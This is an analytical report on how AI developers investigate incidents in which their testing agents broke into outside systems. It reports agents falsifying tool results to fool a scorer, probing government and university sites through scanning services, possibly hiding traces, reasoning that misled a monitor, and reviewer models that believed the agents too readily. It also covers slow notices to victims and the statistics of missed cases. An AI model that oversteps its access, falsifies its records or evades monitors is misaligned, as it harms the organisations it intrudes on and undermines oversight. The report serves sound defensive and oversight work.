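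Anthropic says it will make its offline monitoring harder to mislead. In the meantime, it is running another classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these, but its September assessment gives no results for that classifier. Its larger scan did find the Mythos 5 run again, but it might have missed the run if the agent had given a less familiar excuse.

OpenAI's models had a similar weakness when used as reviewers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of the Hugging Face attack because they had only six days on site and many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Wijk, of METR, said the model's main fault was that "it was very credulous", according to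 The Indian Express.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. The reviewing model's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI reviewer, which suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. This second opinion made the account more lenient, even though the agents who approved the change were taking part in the attack.

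Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, described a different fault, telling The Indian Express that the AI reviewers were "a little bit sloppy". One missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Carelessness can make an incident look better or worse than it was, whereas credulity mostly makes it look better. Checking more transcripts with the same credulous reviewer therefore won't correct that bias.

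This matters for one of the investigation's more reassuring findings, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans. Wijk and colleagues base this on searches by GPT-5.6 Sol, and they acknowledge that its summaries may have been too charitable about deception. The finding may still be right, but if it is wrong, the searches probably undercounted attempts to evade detection.

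GPT-5.6 Sol also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have caught it if it had. Changing the instructions improved the results somewhat. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but no person could have read as much in six days.

### When the recorded result is false

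A reviewer who distrusts an agent's reasoning normally relies on the tool results, since they come from the system the agent was using. In the OpenAI case, some agents had falsified the tool results too. Their transcripts showed one command and its result when the agent had run a different command or changed the result.

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of at least one false tool result in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they evaluated, or about 7%. This doesn't mean that 7% of the agents' actions were false, because one false result was enough for a transcript to be counted. The figure also doesn't describe OpenAI's agents in general, because the investigators received almost entirely runs in which the agent had used the message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs, so if no other agents falsified anything, 96 would be less than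 half a percent of the total.

However, 96 is probably too low for the transcripts examined. The search missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. Wijk and colleagues think this was mostly because the falsification was complicated and hard for the reviewing model to follow. Many transcripts also lacked small parts of the run.

All the false results the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed one word and then paused instead returned a different word immediately. The investigators looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, although a good enough falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. They argue that if agents had learned to falsify results that well, some intermediate cases would be expected in the transcripts.

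The agents wanted to mislead an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. At least 20% of them expressed clear interest in tampering with the record. OpenAI was not using such a scorer. The investigators saw no agent explain its tampering as a way to deceive people. The Indian Express reports that the agents "successfully figured out how to cover up evidence of their actions", which goes further than the investigators' findings. The agents had developed a working technique, but the investigators did not see them use it to hide anything important.

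A false result could mislead a human reviewer, whoever it was meant for. If a transcript shows that a login failed when it succeeded, the reviewer may leave the system's owner off the list of organisations to contact.

The agents' reasoning often revealed that they were falsifying the records of their actions. They showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and several wrote excitedly that a test had worked. A reviewer who read only the tool calls would have missed this clue, which was the plainest one. In the Mythos 5 case, by contrast, the reasoning was misleading and the actions contradicted it. The falsification also required preparatory steps, which appear in the transcripts. If a reviewer finds such steps, every later result in that run is suspect, including those that look ordinary.

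### Safeguards and how far anyone has tested them

The most basic protection is to keep the record where the agent cannot change it. The Hugging Face case was an unplanned test of this. Some agents edited or deleted logs they could reach, but a separate system recorded OpenAI's transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had altered an earlier entry in those transcripts by 13 July. They can't rule out alterations after that date, because OpenAI reported that agents gained deeper access to its infrastructure over the following six days.

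A protected record can still contain false results, because the recording system stores whatever it receives, and an agent that controls part of the machine running its commands may be able to send it false output. The developer therefore needs a second record of what ran, made by a part of the system the agent does not control, to compare with the transcript. In the invented library run, the web tool's log should show a request for the catalogue page at the time given in the transcript. If the log shows a different page, or no request, the transcript is wrong.

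Neither Anthropic nor the investigators at OpenAI report testing such a comparison. Wijk and colleagues instead looked for signs of falsification within the transcripts. This worked for obvious tests but missed known cases. A reviewer could go further by rerunning a sample of harmless commands in a clean copy of the environment and checking that the results match those recorded. This would not work for commands whose results change over time or that would interact with an outside system again.

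A reviewer from a different developer's model family might be less likely to share the agent's habits of thought. These cases did not test that either, because OpenAI's models read the records of OpenAI's agents and Claude read Claude's. Claude and GPT-5 agreed in the leaderboard project, but their agreement did not test whether a persuasive agent could fool them.

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which put other Claude models into the incident transcripts and questioned them as if they had done the work themselves. When questioned at the point in the Mythos 5 transcript just after the model committed to its plan, Mythos 5 admitted about 23% of the time that its reasoning was biased, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so nearly every time. Opus 4.8, the model used in the offline monitor, was among the least likely to acknowledge that the systems in the Mythos 5 and research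 model transcripts were real. Answering as the agent is different from reviewing it, but the results suggest that the choice of reviewer matters a great deal, even among Claude models. A developer could give several candidate reviewers the same known incidents and see which ones accept the agent's reasoning.

People should also read a sample of the transcripts themselves. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked their AI reviewers and caught some errors, though only after some time, and they expect others remain. Anthropic read the outputs its classifiers flagged but could not check everything. Neither measured how often human readers were wrong. Anthropic's July statement is a reminder that people can also accept an agent's account too easily. As a precaution, the human reader could judge the actions and their results and write down a conclusion before reading the agent's reasons.

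## Checking transcripts against records held by others

A reviewer who doubts a transcript can compare it with records that the agent had no way to change. Some of these belong to the evaluator, but most belong to other companies or to the organisations the agent reached. Each owner decides how long to keep its records, so the lifetimes below are only rough:

| Record | What it adds to the transcript | How long it tends to last |
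|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's network logs | Connections that left the sandbox, including those made by programs the agent started | As long as the evaluator chose, if anyone switched logging on |
| Cloud provider's records | Which customer was renting an address at a given time | Billing records usually outlast detailed traffic logs |
| Package registry's records | When a package appeared and disappeared, and how often machines downloaded it | The release history can outlast the package |
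| Public scanning and archiving services | What an outside service fetched for the agent, and when | Many months for public reports, much less for temporary messages |
| Affected organisation's logs | Whether a login worked and what data left the system | Often about 90 days |

Network logs are the easiest records to get because the evaluator owns them. AISI's security monitoring detected its agents using Tor before anyone had read the transcripts. Most web traffic is encrypted, though, so a network log usually shows which address a machine contacted and how much data it received, but not the content.

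An affected organisation may be able to reconstruct far more. According to *Dead drops in public*, a security vendor's article in SC Media, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. It used its own logs and logs the agents had left on a machine they had taken over elsewhere. The vendor's monitoring had also copied 510 files from two public repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen data. These files show some of what the agents took, but they were uploaded over less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

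Disclosure is often slow relative to how long these logs are kept. Manifold Security, an AI security company, collected 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* An organisation that keeps logs for 90 days and first hears of an incident after 70 has 20 days to save the earliest entries.

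### Matching one login across three records

Suppose that the agent that looked up a gardening book also guessed a password for the Millbrook library's staff page. The evaluator sends traffic from this run and 40 others through one shared internet address. The reviewer has these entries:

| Record | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 14:03:10 | Tool call: log in to the staff page. Result: connection timed out |
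| Evaluator's network log | 14:03:11 | Machine 17 connected to the library and received 48 kilobytes |
| Library's web log | 15:07:31 | Successful staff login from the shared address; 48 kilobytes sent |

The library's entry is more than an hour later than the others, so the reviewer first has to check whether it describes the same event. An undisputed request that appears in both records can show how far apart the clocks are. The transcript puts the agent's catalogue search at 14:01:40 and the library's log puts it at 15:06:00, a difference of 1 hour, 4 minutes and 20 seconds. The hour is probably a time zone difference, and the other 4 minutes and 20 seconds suggest that one of the clocks is wrong. Adding the full difference to 14:03:10 gives 15:07:30, within a second of the login.

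All 41 runs use the same address, so the library's log can't show which one logged in. The evaluator's network log identifies the machine because it recorded the login before the machines' traffic merged. The login came from machine 17, which was running the gardening task, so it is a good match for that run.

The records still conflict on the result, which the reviewer should change from "unknown" to "worked". The web tool may have stopped before the whole reply arrived, in which case the agent probably never saw the borrowers' details. Or the agent may have falsified the result, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Either way, the library needs to know that its staff page accepted a guessed password.

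Other mismatches would have different explanations:

- If the library has no entry, it may have deleted its old logs, or a firewall run by another company may have blocked the request before it reached the library.
- If both logs show a login that is missing from the transcript, a program that the agent started may have made it, or part of the transcript may be lost.
- If only the transcript shows a login, the result may be false, or the agent may have gone through another website. The reviewer should search the library's log for the same page and time under any address.
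- If the library has a second login that matches no transcript, another of the 41 runs may have made it, and its transcript may be missing. If the evaluator rents an address that other customers also use, a stranger may be responsible.

### Agents that browsed through a scanning service

Agents linked to OpenAI that had restricted web access reached other sites through urlquery.net, a free security service that opens a submitted link in its own browser and publishes a report of what happened. The agents submitted links and read the data they wanted in the reports. The visited site's log would show urlquery as the visitor, while the evaluator's network log would show only a connection to urlquery. The scan report may be the only outside record that connects the two log entries.

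In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined these reports for Transluce, an independent research lab. They had no access to the agents' transcripts. They published a dataset of about 30,000 scans made between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents.

The earliest clear case is from 6 March, when an agent tried to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics. After a direct request failed, it tried a website that extracts the text of other pages, and when that also failed, it put a small program inside a web address. The same technique appears in thousands of requests from mid-April. Someone or something had also used urlquery in November 2025 to look for Thai government data and historical theme park figures. Those attempts were cruder, and Cable and colleagues are less confident that the same agents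 made them.

Most of the activity looks like agents collecting facts to answer research questions. In three cases, however, they looked for security flaws after ordinary requests had failed. The table combines Transluce's findings with details from Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*:

| Target | Date | Data wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | A photograph | Seven probes, no sign of success |
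| Data USA, which publishes US government data | 28 May | Education statistics | Twelve requests with attempted exploits, no sign of success |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Prescription statistics | Probes blocked; agents got the file from a test server |

In the Australian case, a firewall run by the internet company Cloudflare blocked the agents' first attempts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026). Cloudflare may therefore have better records of those attempts than the institute. The file was public, so the agents exposed no private data, but they got around the site's bot protection.

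### Attributing the requests to OpenAI

Cable and colleagues had no transcripts, so they had to attribute the activity by its resemblance to known agent activity. Other researchers had already documented a group of agents that left each other messages on a public wiki, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. Transluce links the Data USA and Australian cases to that group because the targets, tactics and timing match. It doesn't directly link the New Mexico case to the group.

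The urlquery requests also collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. This is stronger evidence of a connection than a shared target, because unconnected operators would be unlikely to stop on the same day. But similar requests appeared as late as 16 September, and the matching stop date can't show who made those.

Transluce's follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), draws on Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches and saves pages on request. On 17 June, agents used the archive to make more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. The requests included a crude, unsuccessful attempt to make the site's database return records it would normally filter out.

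The data on the site matches a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's public benchmark for web research. The question is which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related bullying. The requests contained the site's codes for the school year, the measure and all four states in the question. More than 10,000 of them also carried a tag beginning "oai", and 99.6% of the tagged requests fitted the question.

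The match with DeepSearchQA is good evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but not of who ran them, because any developer can use a public benchmark. The tag points to OpenAI more directly, although anyone could have added it and it appears in only about 5% of the requests. The attribution to OpenAI is persuasive because the company has confirmed similar activity from the same period.

The evidence in a Canadian case is weaker. Arquivo.pt recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada for information about divorces between 1905 and 1911, and 13 of them contained attempted attacks. The methods and dates resemble those of the OpenAI agents, but Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI. Their caution is sensible because another developer's agents, given an obscure question and limited web access, might well find the same free services.

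OpenAI could settle many of these cases by searching its own transcripts. The archive records the time of each request to the second, and Transluce has published its data, so OpenAI has exact addresses and times to look for. A match would also reveal the agent's instructions, which the public records don't contain.

On 23 September, the day of Transluce's first report, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think the announcement probably overlaps with the case they found.

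Transluce told the US Department of Education about the attempted attack on 25 September, and a spokesperson replied that the department had seen no impact on its services. By then, 100 days had passed since the attempt. If the department keeps detailed logs for only 90 days, it could no longer have checked the individual requests.

### Asymmetric Security's 48 hours

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, ran its own investigation over a weekend in late September. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes 48 hours of work using only public records, mainly scan reports, archived requests and saved wiki messages. The company set out to investigate activity that others had already reported as OpenAI's, so its attribution depends heavily on that earlier work. One connection it draws is based on a wiki message from 21 June, in which an agent asked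 for the same Australian prescription data that agents were seeking through urlquery.

Majid and colleagues found that agents had reached test versions of several sites, including those of the Australian institute, Data USA and the UN's trade and development body. Agents had also looked for exposed configuration files on a climate data site, apparently without success. One scan had preserved enough of an agent's program to show which worksheet of a prescription spreadsheet it read and what averages it calculated. An ordinary web log would have shown only the download. As far as the researchers know, all the data agents obtained from the test systems was public.

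The best-known figure from the investigation is Asymmetric's initial finding of 28 September that agents accessed data from 55 targeted websites, including the FBI's crime data explorer (cited in Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). Most of that data was public. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) describes the 55 sites as "probed". An agent can read a public table without looking for a way around the site's security, so the figure does not establish 55 break-ins.

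Smalley notes that no outside experts had confirmed the findings and that the company gave little detail about how it reached its conclusions. The longer report of 1 October does link to individual scans and archived requests, so readers can check several of its examples themselves.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was reviewing "misaligned model activity" and notifying organisations when it found a potential impact on their systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*. OpenAI added that most of the activity involved "routine research tasks". That is consistent with what both groups found, but it describes the agents' tasks better than their methods, since the agents that probed the New Mexico library were also on a routine task. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the organisations named, said nobody had accessed private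 information.

### What the missing records might mean

Public records may leave out the most important activity. On 14 June, agents used urlquery's browser to open a disposable email inbox and then tried to register a urlquery account with it. Account holders can make their scans private, so Cable and colleagues can't rule out successful attacks that never appeared in public. The Indian Express, citing Asymmetric's findings, reports that the agents did create private accounts.

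Agents also sent data through ntfy, a notification service that deletes messages after 12 hours by default. Investigators can see signs that agents moved data this way but can't recover the data. Majid and colleagues therefore say that public information alone cannot rule out access to sensitive data. This is a realistic concern because an OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June. That case was not among Transluce's three.

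Asymmetric could not establish whether the records are missing because the agents were hiding their activity or because they were only working around the limits of a test. Its co-founder Pippa Thompson told the Financial Times, according to Yeni Şafak, "It's possible that the agents were deliberately using these tools to cover their tracks." But the agents may have chosen ntfy because their own tools couldn't download the data, and an account on a scanning service can provide useful features as well as privacy.

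The ntfy deletions are weak evidence of concealment because they happen by default. Private accounts would be stronger evidence if the agents had chosen privacy when public scans would have worked equally well, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they did. Yeni Şafak reports that agents deleted access logs, which suggests more deliberate action than an expired message or a private scan. People delete records too: an administrator removed the wiki message about prescription data, which survives only because someone had saved a copy.

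The agents' reasoning might show whether they meant to hide anything, although the Mythos 5 case shows the risk of relying on it alone. According to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI χάκαραν 55 κυβερνητικές ιστοσελίδες*, Asymmetric's co-founder Zainab Ali Majid said that OpenAI holds that reasoning, while the victims have some records of what the agents downloaded. She warned that OpenAI's delay in notifying the victims could make a full investigation harder.

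## Telling the affected organisations

An organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion cannot respond by changing its passwords, checking its backups or saving its logs. After Anthropic identified its three July incidents, it took three days to notify the organisations involved. OpenAI took about a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had broken into a health statistics website.

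The website belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. In June, OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on certain medicines in the state of Victoria. The model found a way to run commands on the website's server and opened files that were not public. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

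| | Earliest of Anthropic's July cases | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | April | 18 June |
| Developer found it | 24 July | By 12 August |
| Developer sent notice | 27 July | 10 September |
| From harm to discovery | 85 to 114 days | 55 days |
| From discovery to notice | 3 days | 29 days |
| Total | 88 to 117 days | 84 days |

The break-in happened early on 19 June by Canberra time, so the first and last Medicare counts could be a day shorter. The victim in Anthropic's April case waited at least as long to be told as Services Australia did, because Anthropic was slower to search. Only a weekend passed between Anthropic finding the incidents and contacting the organisations.

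Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by 30 July and was still trying to contact the third. When it last updated its post, on 3 August, it corrected an unrelated detail but did not say whether it had reached the third organisation. In the post, Anthropic mentions a notice to PyPI but none to the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the malicious package, who would also have wanted to check their machines.

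### The email to Services Australia

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian government's response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's notice arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, in an inbox for the public to report security flaws. Qubit's *„Üdv, az OpenAI biztonsági csapata* (2026) reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said staff checked this inbox only once a day and that it received a lot of spam.

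Staff saw the email on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began checking the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, when the agency also informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI had a chance to tell a senior minister earlier. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and critics quickly asked why the company had not raised the break-in at that meeting, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which relays Guardian Australia's reporting. Altman may not have known about the break-in at the time.

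The email's wording probably didn't help. OpenAI wrote that it was reporting "a security vulnerability identified during our review" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*) and recommended that the agency investigate. The email explained that a model had used the flaw to read internal files and create a test file, but it opened like an ordinary report from an outside researcher. Staff handled it like one, first checking whether the flaw was real. If OpenAI had begun by stating that its agent had broken into the server in June, the email might have gone straight to the people who deal with intrusions.

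The email also contained a serious error or omission. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. On 28 September, the company apologised for its handling of the case in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces that account. Unless OpenAI corrected the point privately, Services Australia went 18 days without knowing that it might need to replace the credentials.

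### Sending a notice before the facts are complete

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company should have informed the affected parties much sooner. He said it had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes his new view that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The mistake about credentials supports this view, since the notice was still wrong on one of its most important points after 29 days of waiting.

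Waiting also increases the risk that the victim's logs will be deleted before it can save them. If Services Australia keeps detailed logs for 90 days, it had about six days left to save the entries from 18 June when the email arrived, and it spent five of them confirming the flaw. A notice on 12 August would have left it 35 days. In Anthropic's April case, such logs might have expired by the time the company wrote, however quickly it acted after its review.

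Holding every notice until a review is finished would be even worse, because organisations whose cases were found early would wait for no reason. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide while still working through around 50 petabytes of data. Its review covers testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

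The main argument for waiting to notify an organisation is that a mistaken notice can send its security team looking for an intrusion that never happened. If a developer sends many mistaken notices, people will also stop reading them. A sensible time to notify the organisation is when a person, rather than a scanner, has confirmed that the agent did something unauthorised on the organisation's system. The developer can work out why the agent did it and search for similar runs afterwards.

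Early notices do need corrections. Anthropic had to revise its July account in September, and OpenAI added a fifth Australian service to its list after its apology. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and sends regular updates. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Outsiders cannot easily check either promise, because only the developer knows when it found an incident.

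### What to include and whom to contact

A notice should allow the recipient to find the event in its own records and repair the damage. In the invented case of the guessed password at the Millbrook library, the evaluator could send these details:

| Detail | In the library's notice | What the library can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One login at 14:03:11 on the evaluator's clock, with the date and time zone | Find the entry and save the logs around it |
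| Addresses | The internet address the agent used and the page it reached | Search for other visits from that address |
| Accounts | The staff account whose password the agent guessed | Change the password and check what else the account can open |
| Data | 48 kilobytes received, probably a list of borrowers | Decide whether to warn the borrowers |
| Changes | None found so far | Compare the system with a backup |
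| Left behind | No files or new accounts found so far | Look for any that the evaluator missed |
| Uncertain points | The transcript records a timeout, but the network log shows a reply | Check whether the login worked |
| Contact | A named engineer with a phone number | Ask questions and request the relevant part of the transcript |

The notice should say "none found so far" rather than "none", because the evaluator sees only what the agent's tools returned. It should also ask the library to stop any automatic deletion of old logs. It should not include working passwords, which the evaluator can send securely after reaching the right person.

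That person is usually whoever handles security incidents, and the developer should phone as well as write. An unexpected email about a break-in, asking the recipient to get in touch, looks a lot like a scam, so the recipient needs a way to confirm it is genuine, such as a phone number on the developer's website. For a government system, the developer should inform the national cyber security agency at the same time. In the Medicare case, this would have avoided the five-day delay between OpenAI's email and the agency's report to the Australian Signals Directorate.

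If the developer can't identify the owner, or the owner doesn't answer, the company that hosts the machine can usually pass on a message. An agent may also have affected services that weren't its target, such as the registry that carried the malicious package. These services need notices too, since they may hold accounts the agent created.

### What "had not detected" establishes

The statement that two unnamed organisations had not detected Anthropic's models comes from Anthropic, not from the organisations. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Chan (2026) writes that the two "said" they had not previously detected the activity, which could give the impression that they had spoken to a reporter. But the article quotes neither of them and otherwise attributes its account of the incidents to Anthropic, so it does not independently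 confirm the statement.

The phrase can also cover different situations. An organisation's security tools may have raised no alarm, or raised one that somebody dismissed. Staff may have noticed an outage without suspecting an intruder. The person who took Anthropic's call may not have known what colleagues had seen. A company might rather say it noticed nothing than admit that it ignored a warning. Anthropic also has an interest in reporting that the organisations noticed nothing, because it presents its review as proactive.

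None of this is evidence that the statement is false. The simplest explanation is that nobody noticed, which fits how routine many of the agents' actions would have looked. But two organisations are too few to show how often victims miss such intrusions. The sample is also skewed towards victims who didn't notice, because when a victim notices and complains, the developer learns of the incident without a retrospective review.

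The evidence is better in the Medicare case. The victim is named, and its internal emails from 14 September describe the start of an investigation into "a potential vulnerability", which would be odd if staff had known about the break-in since June. At the hearing, Kwon also agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. But the emails don't rule out an alert in June that nobody followed up.

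Someone would have to examine the organisation's alerts and staff reports from the time of the intrusion to establish whether it detected the intrusion. An outside review of the developer's transcripts, such as the one Anthropic discussed with METR, cannot establish this.

### Withholding names and transcripts

Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts because of the risk to the affected organisations, which is a good reason, at least at first. A transcript can show exactly how the agent got in and may contain passwords that still work, and the Opus 4.7 transcripts could contain strangers' chat histories. Other attackers would know where to look for weak security even if they had only an organisation's name.

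Secrecy also has drawbacks. Because the company is unnamed, the 433 users whose data Opus 4.7 could see don't know to ask about it and have to rely on the company to tell them. Outsiders cannot check when Anthropic's notices arrived or whether they were accurate. Lowenstein Sandler points out that both developers' accounts are largely self-reported.

The Australian case suggests a lot can be made public safely. The government named the affected agency and, at a senator's request, released correspondence showing how slowly the warning was passed on. However, the portal held no individual medical records, so disclosure was less risky than it would be for a company whose users' private messages were exposed. The government was also selective, publishing the recommendations of its own review but not the findings.

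Without naming anyone, Anthropic could publish the dates of its notices and whether each organisation has fixed the problem. It could add names later if the organisations agree. Whatever Anthropic publishes, each organisation should receive the part of the transcript that concerns its own systems.

### Legal duties to notify

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

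Breach-notification laws mostly apply to the organisation that holds the data. Australia's Privacy Act 1988, for example, requires an organisation to tell the regulator and the people affected when a breach of personal information it holds is likely to cause serious harm. In the Medicare case, that duty would have fallen on Services Australia rather than OpenAI, but it probably didn't arise because no personal information appears to have been exposed. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked might well have such a duty, depending on where it operates, but it could not have acted on that duty before Anthropic contacted it.

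Contracts can require AI developers and evaluation firms to notify a company of incidents that affect it, and Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether theirs do. However, many accidental victims will have no agreement with the developer.

Under laws written for AI, developers report incidents to governments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but it defines these mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A break-in at a statistics portal would probably not meet either threshold, and neither reporting rule requires the developer to tell the victim.

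Australia began considering a duty of its own in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the Medicare case, and PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, include the notification requirements for AI firms and whether existing offences and penalties are adequate. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes three that bear on notification and liability:

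- The government should "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time.
- It should explore protections for developers and others who report incidents and near misses promptly.
- It should consider changes to the criminal law, possibly including an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm.

The recommendations themselves create no new duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) correctly states, although Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the reporting as mandatory. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

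Whether the break-in was a crime is less clear than some coverage suggests. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but it also reports that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

If a legal deadline for notification starts when the developer discovers an incident, it would cover OpenAI's 29-day delay but not the 55 days before it. A developer could then avoid the duty by not searching its transcripts, and a victim that had noticed nothing would be unlikely to expose it. Protecting developers that report promptly would make searching less risky for them, but the law would probably also have to require them to search.

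## Judging how much a review missed

A law that required developers to search their transcripts would also need a way to tell a thorough search from a careless one. Nobody can directly count the harmful runs that a search missed, but a few simple calculations can put an upper limit on their number. Developers already have most of the data for these calculations.

### Finding the known cases again

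Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found all four break-ins that the company already knew about, but four cases are too few to show that the scan's recall was close to 100%. A scan with a recall of only 50% would still find all four about 6% of the time, because ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16.

By convention, statisticians rule out a value at 95% confidence if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. If the recall is r, the chance of finding all four cases is r × r × r × r. This comes to 5% when r is about 0.47 (the fourth root of 0.05), so Anthropic's result supports a recall of about 47% or more. The true figure could be much higher, but it would take more known cases to show it:

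| Known cases, all found again | Lowest recall supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

The same reasoning applies to tests of live safeguards. Anthropic reports that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, but three out of three is only enough to support a block rate of at least 37%.

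Even the 47% minimum is probably too high for the scan. The calculation treats the four incidents as independent tests, but they were very similar because all four arose in one partner's capture-the-flag exercises. A scan that recognises one will probably recognise the others. If the four count as only two independent tests, the minimum falls to 22%.

Anthropic also designed the scan after studying these incidents. If it chose search terms that it knew would catch them, the scan would have found them no matter how badly it did on unfamiliar cases, so the result would not support any minimum detection rate.

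The fact that the scan found no new break-ins is more informative. If recall was only 47% and the transcripts contained five more incidents of the same kind, the scan would have had a 53% chance of missing each one and about a 4% chance (0.53^5) of missing all five. So there probably aren't many more incidents like the four. But we can't conclude much about harm that looks different, because the scan might miss it nearly every time.

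### Reading a sample of what the scan rejected

A reviewer can look for unfamiliar harm by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the scan did not flag. If 3 in every 10,000 unflagged transcripts were harmful, each one sampled would have a 0.9997 chance of being harmless, and the chance that all of a sample of 10,000 were harmless would be 0.9997 to the power 10,000, or about 5%. A reviewer who reads 10,000 and finds no harm can therefore rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000 with roughly 95% confidence. For any clean sample, the reviewer can estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of transcripts read.

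Anthropic's first filter left about 472 million transcripts unflagged, so a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about 140,000 harmful runs among them. There is no reason to think that so many exist, but the sample could not rule that out. Reading the sample would also take one person about a year.

Reviewers would have to read about 14 million transcripts to bring the limit down to 100 harmful runs, more than the 9.2 million that Claude read in the scan's second stage. At GPT-5's price in September 2025, a model could read 14 million average-length transcripts for about $2 million. But the model might overlook harm too, and if it caught 80% of harmful runs, every limit would rise by a quarter.

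Random checks set a much tighter limit on the number of missed harmful runs when the group is smaller. A clean sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's July set of 141,006 runs would limit the harmful runs among the rest to about 40. Many of the agents in the larger scan may never have had a connection to anything outside. If network records proved this for all but 2 million of the unflagged transcripts, a clean sample of 10,000 from those 2 million would reduce the limit from 140,000 harmful runs to about 600.

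### Planting test cases

When real cases are scarce, reviewers can make artificial ones. They might rewrite 100 ordinary transcripts so that the agent gets into an outside machine, then mix them into the archive before the scan. If the scan flags 90 of them, its recall on planted cases is about 90%, with a plausible range of roughly 82% to 95%, which is far narrower than the range from four known incidents.

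However, the result applies only to harm that resembles the planted cases, and people tend to plant obvious ones. A reviewer who has read the scanner's instructions may write the kind of break-in those instructions describe. An artificial run of 50 actions is also easier to search than a real one of 1,800. If the same model writes the test cases and scans for them, the cases may match the patterns it already detects.

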